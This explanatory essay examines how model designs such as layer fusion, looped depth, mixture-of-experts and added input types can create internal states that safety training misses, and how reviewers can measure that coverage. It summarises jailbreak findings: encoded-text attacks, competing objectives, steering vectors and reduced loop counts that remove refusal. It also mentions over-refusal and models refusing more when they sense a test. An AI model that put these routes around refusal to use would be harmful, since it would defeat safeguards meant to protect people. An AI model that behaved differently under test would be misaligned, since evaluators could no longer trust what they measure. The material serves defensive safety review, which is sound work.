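# How architecture choices widen what safety training must cover

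## What safety training reaches, and how architecture changes it

Developers use safety training to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It comes late in development, after capability training, a broad term for the stages in which the model learns from far more data to understand its inputs and do tasks. Developers run safety training on a limited set of examples, with the model in a particular configuration. Several recent designs let a model accept more kinds of input, or process the same input in more than one way. Researchers have only begun to test whether refusal still holds in configurations that no safety example covered.

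### Layers, internal states and safety training

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, an attention step updates each token's vector using information from the tokens before it, and then a small neural network, the MLP, transforms each vector separately. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) write the layer of a GPT-style model, in slightly simplified notation, as c = a + Attention(LN(a)), followed by b = c + MLP(LN(c)). Here a is the incoming sequence of vectors, b is the outgoing one, and LN rescales each vector to a standard size. The model's internal states are the vectors that one part of it passes to the next while processing an input. After the last layer, the model converts the final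 state into probabilities for the next token.

Safety training usually takes one of two forms, or both in turn. One is supervised fine-tuning, which pairs harmful requests with written refusals and adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the refusal more probable. The training data also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, because without them the model may learn to refuse everything.

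Preference optimization instead starts from comparisons, in which a person or another model sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) used the common two-step recipe. The first step trained a reward model on a public dataset with 160,000 prompts. This model gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other one, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. In the second step, the language model writes responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, makes the high-scoring ones more probable, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the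 comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Safety training computes an error from the model's output and traces it back through whatever produced that output. Suppose a single weight matrix W turns a state h into Wh. One training step on an example with state h changes W by −ηδhᵀ, where δ is the error signal and η the step size. For another state h′, this shifts the matrix's output by −ηδ(h·h′). A state that overlaps strongly with h gets much the same correction, and one at right angles to h gets none. A real network has many layers and nonlinear steps, so this is only a sketch. But it shows why safety training acts directly only on the states its examples produce, and why behaviour in other states depends on how much they have in common with the trained ones, a dependence called "generalization" here.

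### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named this problem "mismatched generalization". It occurs when an input is out-of-distribution for the safety data (unlike anything in it) but well within what pretraining, the first and largest part of capability training, has covered. The model can then follow an instruction in a form it has never seen refused. In the paper's clearest example, GPT-4 read and answered a harmful request in a standard text encoding. The paper also describes a different failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Attacks drawing on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts evaluated.

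The percentages in that study are out of date because its strongest models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, have long been superseded. The recommendation is less dated. Wei and colleagues asked for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they guard, and warned that scaling up could widen the mismatch if developers did not extend safety training to keep up.

The mismatch has since appeared in current models, even without disguised text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusal learned in text does not always carry over when a frontier model controls a robot. The evidence is limited because the study used one wording per task, few trials per condition, and a language model to judge the simulated runs. The results may still understate the problem, because a model that recognizes a test tends to refuse more.

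Part of the explanation may be that refusal is a special-case behaviour rather than a broad skill. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds that a model's replies to harmful instructions resemble one another far more than its replies to ordinary ones, and that training on one fixed refusal has much the same effect as training on a fixed, unrelated sentence. Earlier work reviewed in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this. It found that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply and depends on a small set of weights that can be removed without making the model less useful. Such a narrow behaviour could still switch on everywhere it should, but its narrowness makes it important to know which states switch it on.

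### Which states, and who can produce them

Talk of "unfamiliar" states tends to run together three situations that deserve different expectations.

*Untrained states* are ones that no stage of training produced. Bachu and colleagues created such states by cutting the image encoder short, which gave language models image features in a form their training had not used. Any of a model's abilities may fail in an untrained state, including basic competence. *Running Fewer Loops* notes that cutting the loop count harms fluency along with refusal, so a test that treats every non-refusal as harmful would include garbled text. An untrained state is dangerous only if the model's abilities survive in it better than refusal does.

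*Capability-only states* are ones that capability training produced and safety training did not, so the model's competence in them is not in doubt. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contains an unusually clear example. Grounding means locating an object in an image and answering with its coordinates. The researchers kept all of the model's ordinary grounding data but taught refusal only through questions about images. Refusal of harmful grounding requests stayed near the level of the base model. When they instead taught refusal only through grounding requests, refusal rose for both grounding requests and questions about images, but over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) reached 55.0% on MOSSBench, a benchmark of harmless image questions.

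*Safety-trained states* are states that both kinds of training produced. Refusal can still fail in these states, but the cause must be something other than the range of the safety data, such as competing objectives or too few examples, so widening that range will not by itself fix the failure.

A user who can only type can produce only finitely many internal states, because there are finitely many prompts of a given maximum length. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a fixed vector to a model's internal states, a common laboratory method for switching refusal off, almost surely yields states that no prompt produces. So when such an edit works, that doesn't prove a user could get the same result by typing. The theorem covers only exact matches, and a prompt might in principle produce a state close enough to cause the same behavior,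 though they found no close match when they searched on three open-weight models.

Jiang and Haghtalab show that, for almost every setting of the weights, a stack of transformer layers can produce any output vectors, given the right input vectors. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because Jiang and Haghtalab assume direct control of the input vectors, which people who type do not have. People who upload images have somewhat more control. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) pointed out that image input is continuous and high-dimensional, so an attacker can adjust it very finely. The operator may also decide how many loops run or which encoder layer the model reads, and anyone can be the operator of a model with open weights.

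### Four designs

*Multi-layer feature fusion.* A vision-language model usually connects an image encoder to an already trained language model through a small network called the projector. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns that the fine-tuning this involves can itself degrade safety alignment. In the simple version, the language model receives features from a single encoder layer near the end, while fusion supplies features from several layers. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of the encoder, passes each through its own projector and adds the results to the states of the first three language-model layers. This keeps both low-level detail and high-level meaning without lengthening the input. IBM's Granite Vision 4.1 has seven additional entry points, three for intermediate encoder features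 and four for spatial ones, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* by Du, Nian and colleagues (2026). IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* explains that this design is meant to combine semantic grounding with fine spatial detail, which matters for reading invoices and charts. Both models' designs descend from DeepStack, but the original DeepStack sent higher-resolution crops of the image through a single encoder layer, so a model with that label does not necessarily fuse layers.

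In models with *adaptive depth*, the number of layers or loops that run can vary by token, request or deployment. Some models stop early, while looped language models send their states through the same block of layers repeatedly. ByteDance's Ouro models, released in late 2025, learned to make up to four passes. According to *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026), looped models are attractive because they use parameters efficiently, since each extra pass adds computation but no new weights. A variable loop count also lets an operator use less computation on easy requests.

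A mixture-of-experts design replaces the single MLP in a layer with many, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain the mechanism in *Mixture-of-Experts*. A router multiplies the token's state by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, turns the scores into probabilities, runs the k experts with the highest probabilities, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those probabilities. It does this separately for each token at each layer, so two tokens in the same sentence can take different routes. Designers use this approach because it adds capacity without a matching rise in computation per token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the model in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement, has 397 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. An expert that the router never picks during safety training receives no error signal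 from the safety examples.

*Added modalities.* A modality is a type of input, such as text, images, audio or video. Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B accepts all four, with separate encoders for vision and sound, so it can do work that would otherwise need a chain of models. It is also a mixture-of-experts model. ElKady and colleagues traced its routing and found that in the first 28 of its 48 layers, the choice of experts depended mostly on the type of input and very little on the topic. Safety training on text alone may therefore have little effect on some of the experts that process speech.

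What these designs add for a user differs from what they add for an inner layer:

| Design | What a user can newly send | What inner layers newly receive |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer feature fusion | Nothing; the images are the same | Additional image features, often at several layers |
| Adaptive depth | Nothing, unless the service lets users set the depth | States after fewer or more passes |
| Mixture-of-experts | Nothing | Outputs of varying combinations of experts |
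| Added modalities | Images, audio or video | States that begin in a new encoder |

### The claim and its rival

The concern that safety training may not cover all the inputs such designs allow goes back, at least for fusion, to two short paragraphs in the discussion section of *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu et al., ICML 2025). The paper says that models which combine several encoder layers "expand input space and increase OOD [out-of-distribution] risks", and that as models take in images, video and speech, the interactions among them make alignment more complex. An appendix describes the paper's finding as a safety blind spot rather than a new jailbreak.

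The discussion by Bachu and colleagues goes further than their experiments, which tested early exits from the image encoder rather than fusion. Exiting early produces untrained states, but a developer who ships a fused model has trained it in fused form, so its states in ordinary use are at worst capability-only. Whether they are also safety-trained depends on whether the safety data contained images. The phrase "input space" is literally accurate for an added modality but loose for fusion, because the fused features are a fixed function of the same image. The vectors grow longer, but the set of images a user can send does not change. Fusion does change which differences between images reach the language model, since intermediate layers retain details that the final layers may discard.

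One objection is that a larger space does no harm if refusal generalizes across it. Capabilities routinely generalize to new inputs even though training data doesn't cover every state. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that on data with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls within the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. If models work anyway, falling outside that region is not in itself a sign of danger. New pathways may also have little influence. When Du and colleagues recoloured an object only in the features that Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B receive at their additional entry points, none of the models' answers about photographs changed, though those features had more influence when the main image input was degraded.

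The best evidence for the reply comes from languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes safety training in 44 languages and testing in 60. After training, harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that receive real help, was at most 1.2 percentage points higher in the 16 untrained languages than in the trained ones. *ACTR* (2026) also reports consistent gains in four languages left out of its training, including Swahili and Javanese. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) is less encouraging, because training on safety data in well-resourced languages alone always did worse than a method that included other languages. But one model with only that narrower training still complied with just 1.16% of harmful requests on one benchmark.

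A possible mechanism involves single directions in a model's internal states that researchers have found switch refusal on or off. A 2025 study found that these directions transfer almost perfectly between languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik added, and found the transfer "graded rather than binary". Directions from languages in which the model was already at least partly safe transferred broadly, but those from languages in which it was badly misaligned did not work reliably in any language.

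Refusal can generalize well beyond the requests used in training, but how well depends on what changes. The grounding experiments varied both topic and form. Within the grounding form, a model that had learned refusals only for biased requests refused 78.5% of directly harmful ones, although its refusal rate was 25.6% on another benchmark it had never trained on. Almost nothing carried over from image questions to grounding. A new language is in one respect an easy test, since the model still processes the words through the same layers the same number of times. Changing the depth alters the computation itself. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* found that the same query could draw different safety behaviour at different loop counts, and that ordinary supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization did not close the gap.

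## Listing what a design adds and measuring how much of it safety data reach

Refusal carries over well to new languages but poorly to some changes in how a model runs, so a review has to start from the changes that a particular design allows. The reviewer first lists every choice that can vary while the model is in use, then measures coverage, which is the share of the resulting possibilities that the safety data exercise. Both steps require judgment, because coverage for the same safety data can be nearly 100% or nearly zero depending on what the reviewer counts.

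### The inventory

For each choice, the inventory should record who or what makes it, how often it can change, and how many values it can take. The choices about layers, loops and experts together determine a token's computation path, meaning the parts of the model that process it. A setting combines a computation path with a type of input, such as two loops with an image.

Routing produces the largest counts. A router that selects k of E experts can form E!/(k!(E − k)!) different sets. Selecting 2 of 8 experts gives 28 sets, 8 of 64 gives about 4.4 billion, and 8 of 128 gives about 1.4 trillion. These counts are for one layer, and they multiply across layers. Even with 28 sets per layer, a token has about 2 × 10^46 possible routes through 32 layers.

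The number of paths through a model with adaptive depth depends heavily on how its depth can vary. If a model can skip any of its 32 layers, each layer is either on or off, and a token has 2^32 possible paths, or about 4.3 billion. If it can only stop early, there are 32. A looped model that makes up to four passes has four possible depths if the operator sets the depth for a whole request. If the model instead picks a depth for each token, a reply of 100 tokens has 4^100 possible sequences of depths, or roughly 10^60. The sequence matters because attention lets each token draw on the states of earlier tokens.

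| Choice | Who or what makes it | How often it can change | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-encoder layers that feed the language model | Developer | Never, in ordinary use | 1 |
| Number of loops, up to four | Operator or model | Per deployment, request or token | 4 |
| Stopping after any of 32 layers | Operator or model | Per deployment, request or token | 32 |
| Skipping any of 32 layers | Model | Per token | About 4.3 billion |
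| 2 of 8 experts | Router | Per token and layer | 28 |
| 8 of 64 experts | Router | Per token and layer | About 4.4 billion |
| 8 of 128 experts | Router | Per token and layer | About 1.4 trillion |
| Which of text, image, audio and video are present | User | Per request | 15 |

Some factors, such as image resolution and background noise, vary continuously, so the reviewer has to divide them into bins, such as low, medium and high, before counting them. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) makes binning a general requirement for testing combinations of factors. The reviewer has to judge which differences matter when choosing the bins, and a failure that occurs only in part of a bin is easy to miss.

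### Why the counts do not measure risk

Suppose u(s) is the share of harmful requests that arrive in setting s, and p(s) is the rate of harmful compliance there. The overall rate of harmful compliance is the sum of u(s) × p(s) over all settings. If an attacker can choose the setting, the relevant rate is the largest p(s) among the settings the attacker can reach. Neither expression includes the number of settings, although a longer list gives an attacker more chances to find one where p(s) is high.

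Most of the paths in the table have a u(s) of practically zero. When a router picks 8 of 128 experts in a layer, 1.4 trillion different sets are possible. A million tokens can produce at most a million of them, which is less than 0.0001%. Real traffic produces even fewer, because the router responds to patterns in the tokens rather than choosing at random.

Many paths also behave alike. For any set of 8 experts out of 128, 960 other sets differ from it by one expert. If the router gives that expert a small weight, swapping it barely changes the layer's output, so treating those 960 sets as separate risks would make no sense.

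A design that adds only a few things can be worse for safety than one that adds many. According to *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, a looped model with four depths can lose much of its refusal behaviour at the lower ones. Multi-layer feature fusion adds only one path in ordinary use, but every image passes through it.

The inventory is useful mainly for finding choices that the safety data never varied. A reviewer can test every value of a choice that has only four, but when there are a trillion, the reviewer has to group paths that are likely to behave alike. Coverage measures are attempts to do this.

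### Choosing what to count

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general formula that fits most of these measures:

coverage(f, D) = Σ φ(f(u, D)) / |U|, summed over every unit u in U.

Here f is the model, D is a dataset, and U is the set of units the reviewer chose to count, such as neurons, experts or settings. The rule φ scores what happened in each unit, usually as 1 if the data exercised the unit and 0 if not.

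Software engineers normally let D be a set of tests and use coverage to judge whether the testing was thorough. Here, D should first be the safety training data. A reviewer can then run the same calculation on the tests. Tests that cover units the safety training missed are a good sign, because nobody yet knows how the model behaves there.

Expert routing shows how much depends on U. With 8 of 128 experts, 16 tokens could in principle exercise every expert in a layer. Exercising every pair of experts would take at least 291 tokens, because there are 8,128 pairs and each token uses 28 of them. Exercising every set of eight would take 1.4 trillion. The simplest of these measures, the share of experts activated, is

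expert coverage = (number of experts that at least m safety tokens reach) / (L × E),

where L is the number of layers with experts and E is the number of experts in each. With m = 1, a single stray token is enough to count an expert as covered, even though one token does little to train it. A higher m is safer. It also helps to weight each expert by its share of ordinary traffic, so that experts that hardly ever run don't drag the figure down. Even a well-weighted figure leaves open whether the experts in question have any effect on refusal.

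*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that a coverage measure needs, whatever its units: adding examples should never lower the figure, their order should not matter, and the figure should have a known maximum. A leading measure called NLC, which adds up how strongly neurons vary together, lacks all three. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the original inputs are still there. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any input that lowers the total, but then the result depends on the order of the inputs. On image classifiers, shuffling the test set changed the result by up to 10.42%.

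Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the NLC total in every case they examined. They recommend reporting coverage for each layer separately. Qwen3-VL, for example, adds its extra image features at the first three language-model layers, so a single total could hide how well the data cover the layers that the new design affects.

### Neuron coverage

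*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. Code coverage says little about a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same lines of code. The differences lie in the numbers that flow through them. A neuron, in this context, is one of the numbers that a layer produces, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that exceed a threshold t for at least one input:

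NC(D) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in D}| / |N|,

where N is the set of all neurons and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its layer. On three small networks that recognize handwritten digits, the standard set of 10,000 test images reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage.

Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold, and no single threshold gives the correct figure. In Ren and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2, one collection of text covered 96.6% of neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 60.3% at 0.5 and 37.1% at 0.75. A finer variant divides each neuron's usual range into k intervals and counts the share that the data reach. This avoids a single cut-off but requires a choice of k.

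A more basic problem is that neuron coverage measures each neuron separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the safety data produce the states (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neuron coverage is then 100%, although the data never produced (1, 1). New designs often create unseen combinations like this one by joining familiar parts in unfamiliar ways.

#### Whether it predicts faults

The main argument for neuron coverage was that tests with higher coverage would find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, using eight networks that classified images or steered cars. They took two standard algorithms that alter an image slightly so that a network gives a wrong output, and added a term that spreads activity over more neurons. They varied the strength of this term and other parameters to produce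 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage, containing more than 200,000 images in total.

Harel-Canada and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the success of the attacks in only 2 of their 64 results, and a negative one in 33. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 of the 64 results. They warn against making coverage the goal, because a test generator designed to increase coverage can produce strange inputs that reveal little, but they do not call the measure useless.

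Two earlier papers had raised doubts. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding given in its title. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why some studies had seemed to find the opposite. Those studies had searched for adversarial inputs, which are plentiful throughout the space that the criteria divide up, so they probably found faults because of that search rather than because of high coverage.

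#### Evidence from language models

Ren and colleagues ran a similar check on transformer language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They altered letters or words in text that a model handled correctly. Only some of the alterations changed the model's answer, so the researchers could separate the effect of an error from the effect of unfamiliar text. Text that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than text that did not. For one criterion, which counts neurons that leave their usual range, coverage in decoder-only models rose by 0.221 with alterations that caused errors and by 0.216 with those that did not, so nearly all of the increase came from the text being unfamiliar.

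Ren and colleagues did find that coverage could distinguish varied datasets from repetitive ones, ranking them in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations, which would be useful for spotting repetitive safety data. But the expected order assumes that the repetitive datasets lack diversity, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues dispute this. Ren and colleagues made those datasets by taking a small sample and adding many slightly altered copies, following the work that introduced NLC. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined image datasets of this kind, they found that even 100 randomly chosen originals preserved most of the diversity of the full set.

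The most favourable study is by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. They measured coverage on 1,500 ordinary queries to four models, then added 500 queries of various kinds. Paraphrases of the ordinary queries raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by 3.16% on average, and jailbreak attempts raised it by 15.23%. They judged neuron coverage to be "relatively effective", along with a related measure that counts neurons that are ever among the most active in their layer.

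This result is weaker than it looks because jailbreak prompts often use long, odd templates, and the study didn't compare them with equally odd but harmless prompts. The largest rise in neuron coverage, 24.07%, also occurred in Pythia-12B, which had no safety training and so no refusal behaviour to lose. The measure therefore can't be detecting gaps in safety training. In the MLP layers, the jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by only 2.96%.

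Low neuron coverage may be a reason for reviewers to examine the safety data more closely, but they still need to examine the data when coverage is high.

### Counting features related to safety

One response to these failures is to count only those parts of a model's internal states that have something to do with safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, start with 100 harmful prompts and record the model's states in its middle layers. They then use principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to extract 64 directions. The score of a new prompt x on direction j is

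f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ),

where v_j is the direction, h(x) is the model's state and μ is the average state for the original harmful prompts. A direction counts as covered if at least one prompt scores above a threshold on it. Other versions of the measure count pairs of directions that are active in the same prompt, or clusters of similar prompts.

This removes much of the noise. When Wei, Zhang and colleagues added harmless prompts to tests from the safety benchmark SorryBench, five neuron-level measures rose by 21.56% on average, while their own measure rose by 0.76%. Neuron coverage rose even less, by 0.56%, but it had already reached 99% before they added anything, so it had little room to rise whatever they added. On another benchmark, adding successful jailbreaks raised their measure by 17.89% and the neuron-level measures by 12.89%.

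The method can still miss directions that matter in new architectures, because the 64 directions come from text prompts to a model running in its normal configuration. If spoken requests differ from typed ones along some other direction, the list won't include it, and the safety data can reach full coverage of the list without covering that direction. A reviewer would have to extract the directions again with prompts from every new type of input and at every depth.

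Two other recent methods apply the idea to training data, which is closer to what a review needs. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Less is Enough* (2026) computes the features as z = ReLU(xW), where x is the state and W is a learned matrix with many more columns than rows. The method lists the features that matter for a task, removes those the training data already activate, and generates new examples for the rest.

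*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a learned dictionary of features to measure coverage, the share of those features that safety data activate. Drawing more examples from an ordinary safety corpus raised coverage only slowly, because the remaining features were rare. Writing examples aimed at those features reached 99.74% coverage with the same number of examples. This shows that developers can fill gaps in coverage efficiently once they have a list of them. But a dictionary learned from text processed at full depth may describe the states at another depth badly, so the list can omit the states that a new design adds. Training on an example that activates a feature also does not guarantee that the model will refuse whenever that feature is active.

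### Measuring distance from the safety data

A reviewer can measure how far each state is from the states that safety training produced, instead of sorting states into covered and uncovered. This distance reflects how training works more closely than neuron coverage does, because a training step on one state also corrects other states to the extent that they overlap with it.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, developed two versions. The first estimates how densely the training states are packed around a new state. Each training state contributes a smooth bump K, and the average height of the bumps at the new state gives its density:

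density(x) = (1/n) Σ K(a(x) − a(x_i)), and surprise(x) = −log density(x),

where a(x) is the vector of neuron outputs for input x, and the sum runs over the n training inputs x_i. Surprise is high where training states are sparse. Their other version is for classifiers. It takes the distance from the new state to the nearest training state of the same class, and divides it by the distance from that training state to the nearest one of a different class.

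A third option is Mahalanobis distance, d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)), where μ is the average of the reference states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A displacement counts for less in directions where the reference states vary more. *TrajGuard* (2026) computes this distance in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to detect jailbreaks while the model is writing its reply. Its reference states come from harmless prompts, but a coverage review should take them from the safety data.

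To turn distance into a coverage figure, the reviewer can take a sample H of states from the setting in question and compute the share of them within some distance τ:

distance coverage = |{h in H : d(h) ≤ τ}| / |H|.

One reasonable τ is the distance that includes 95% of safety examples held out of the calculation of μ and Σ. If a new setting scores close to 95%, its states look much like safety-trained ones by this measure, whereas a score of 10% means most of them lie outside the familiar region. Kim, Feldt and Yoo similarly had to choose an upper limit on surprise, because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. They divided the range below that limit into buckets and counted how many the tests filled.

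Measuring distance from the capability data as well helps distinguish capability-only states from untrained ones. States that are close to the capability data but far from the safety data are probably capability-only, while states that are far from both are probably untrained.

Zhou and colleagues ruled out distance measures for large language models because comparing each new state with every state from the training data would take too long, and the states for just 8,000 queries filled 5.2 terabytes. These problems are less of an obstacle when new states are compared only with those from the safety data, which make up a tiny part of the total. Mahalanobis distance also requires only an average and a covariance matrix for each layer. If each state has 4,096 entries, the matrix has about 17 million, which is easy to store, though estimating it takes many thousands of examples.

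Interpreting a state's distance from the safety data is the harder problem. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping regions of a model's internal space, but Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary queries, refused queries and successful attacks fell into separate clusters in one of the last layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. These findings are compatible, because separate clusters can lie in the same broad region. Together they mean that overall closeness to the safety data is weak evidence of refusal, since a state could be close in most respects but differ in the one direction that triggers refusal. A state that is far from the data because the input is in an unfamiliar language may also still lead to refusal. Distance is therefore useful for deciding where to test first, but it does not replace testing.

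### Testing each setting

The most direct approach is to send harmful requests in each setting and count how often the model complies. Unlike the measures above, this needs no access to the model's internal states, and it records the behaviour this review is about. The drawback is that it requires many tests.

Suppose the model complies with a share p of harmful requests in some setting. The chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests with no failures, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This "rule of three" is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a new technique is safe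 because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose a model can run at four depths and accepts 24 variants of input. That makes 96 settings, and running 300 tests in each comes to 28,800 tests. These cover only harmful requests, so checking for over-refusal requires additional tests with harmless requests.

Even 28,800 tests don't give 95% confidence in all the settings at once. If the true failure rate were exactly 1% everywhere, about 5 of the 96 settings would still show no failures in 300 tests by chance. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the same kind of calculation works at other confidence levels. To have 95% confidence that all 96 rates are below 1%, the reviewer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 96, which raises the requirement to 753 tests per setting, or 72,288 in all. For 95% confidence in a single setting, one failure in n tests raises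 the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so confirming a rate below 1% would take roughly 474 tests instead of 300.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, makes explicit that the rule assumes independent tests. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests are not 300 independent tests, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The bound also applies only to requests drawn from the same distribution as the test requests, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for a wording that works.

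High failure rates take far fewer tests to detect. Thirty tests with no failures put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, and a setting with a true failure rate of 20% has only about a 0.1% chance of passing all thirty. Screening all 96 settings takes 2,880 tests. This is probably the better plan for a first review, since an untested setting might fail a large share of the time. The reviewer can save the 300-test standard for settings that pass the screen and that people will use.

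### Testing pairs instead of every setting

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of settings to test. Its most common form, pairwise testing, includes every pair of values from different factors at least once, but not every larger combination. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) justifies this approach on the grounds that most software failures involve an interaction between only a few parameters.

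When depth and input variant are the only two factors, pairwise testing doesn't reduce the number of settings to test, because every pair of a depth and a variant is already one of the 96 complete settings. It helps only if the 24 variants break down into separate factors. Suppose, for illustration, that they combine four input types, three languages and two styles of request. With depth, that makes four factors, with 4, 4, 3 and 2 values, and 62 pairs of values to cover. A well-chosen list of 16 settings covers them all. At 300 tests per setting, the total falls from 28,800 to 4,800.

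A reviewer can apply the same counting to the training data by listing the pairs of values that can occur in use and calculating the share that never occurs in the safety data. If the safety examples include all three languages and both styles of request, but all are text processed at full depth, they contain 17 of the 62 pairs and miss the other 73%. The same data cover only 6 of the 96 complete settings. The list of missing pairs is more useful than either percentage, because the developer can see from each missing pair what kind of example to add.

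The saving depends on the assumption that no important failure requires three or more factors to coincide. Suppose a model fails only when it runs one loop on speech in one particular language. The 16 settings cover only 16 of the 48 combinations of depth, input type and language, so the tests have a one-in-three chance of including the one that fails. The evidence for the assumption comes from conventional software, where a particular condition often triggers a fault in a particular piece of code. In a neural network, many small effects can add up, so a model might keep refusing after any two changes but stop after a third.

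For language models, there is often a better way to spend 4,800 tests:

| Plan | Settings tested | Tests in each | Total | 95% upper bound if there are no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every setting | 96 | 300 | 28,800 | 1% in each setting |
| Every setting, with joint confidence | 96 | 753 | 72,288 | 1% in all settings at once |
| Pairwise | 16 | 300 | 4,800 | 1% in each of the 16; none for the other 80 |
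| Every setting, fewer tests | 96 | 50 | 4,800 | 6% in each setting |

With 50 tests in every setting, each pair of a depth and an input type still gets 300 tests, spread over the six combinations of language and style. The reviewer can therefore put the average failure rate for that pair below 1%. Pairwise testing would give the same bound for only one of the six settings and leave the other five untested. It makes more sense when each additional setting takes a lot of work, for instance because it needs its own deployment or newly recorded speech. Changing the number of loops usually takes almost no work, so there is little reason to leave any depth out.

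## Checking image features taken from several encoder layers

Multi-layer feature fusion adds only one setting in ordinary use, so a reviewer can test that setting directly instead of sampling from a long list. The risk is harder to predict, because the concern about fusion comes from experiments in which Bachu and colleagues stopped the image encoder before its final layer. Whether fused models lose refusals in the same way depends on how the image reaches the language model in each case.

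### How the parts fit together

LLaVA-1.5, the open model in most of these experiments, has the usual three parts. Its image encoder, a 24-layer version of CLIP, divides an image into 576 patches and represents each patch as a vector, which the layers update in turn. A two-layer projector converts each vector into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the 576 converted vectors together with the text of the request. It normally receives P(e_24), where e_l is the set of patch vectors after encoder layer l and P is the projector.

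*Dense Connector for MLLMs* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the common recipe for joining a pretrained encoder and language model, which has two stages of capability training. The first stage trains only the projector, on 558,000 captioned images. The second trains both the projector and the language model on 665,000 conversations, while the encoder stays frozen.

Most systems use only the last encoder layer or the one before it because late layers carry the most information about an image's meaning, which a language model mainly needs, and because using one layer keeps the input short. Habit is another reason. Yao and colleagues point out that the encoder already computes the earlier layers' features, so using them takes little extra computation, and that different layers respond to different regions of an image.

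### Two ways to fuse layers

Yao and colleagues tried three versions of their connector. One adds tokens: it takes features from layers 8, 16 and 24, averages the first two sets down to 72 vectors each, and sends all 720 vectors through the projector. Another keeps 576 vectors but makes each one three times as long, by joining the three layers' vectors for the same patch end to end. The version that worked best draws on every layer. It averages the layers in two groups and joins both averages to the final layer's vector:

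g_1 = (e_1 + … + e_12)/12, g_2 = (e_13 + … + e_24)/12, and the language model receives P([g_1; g_2; e_24]).

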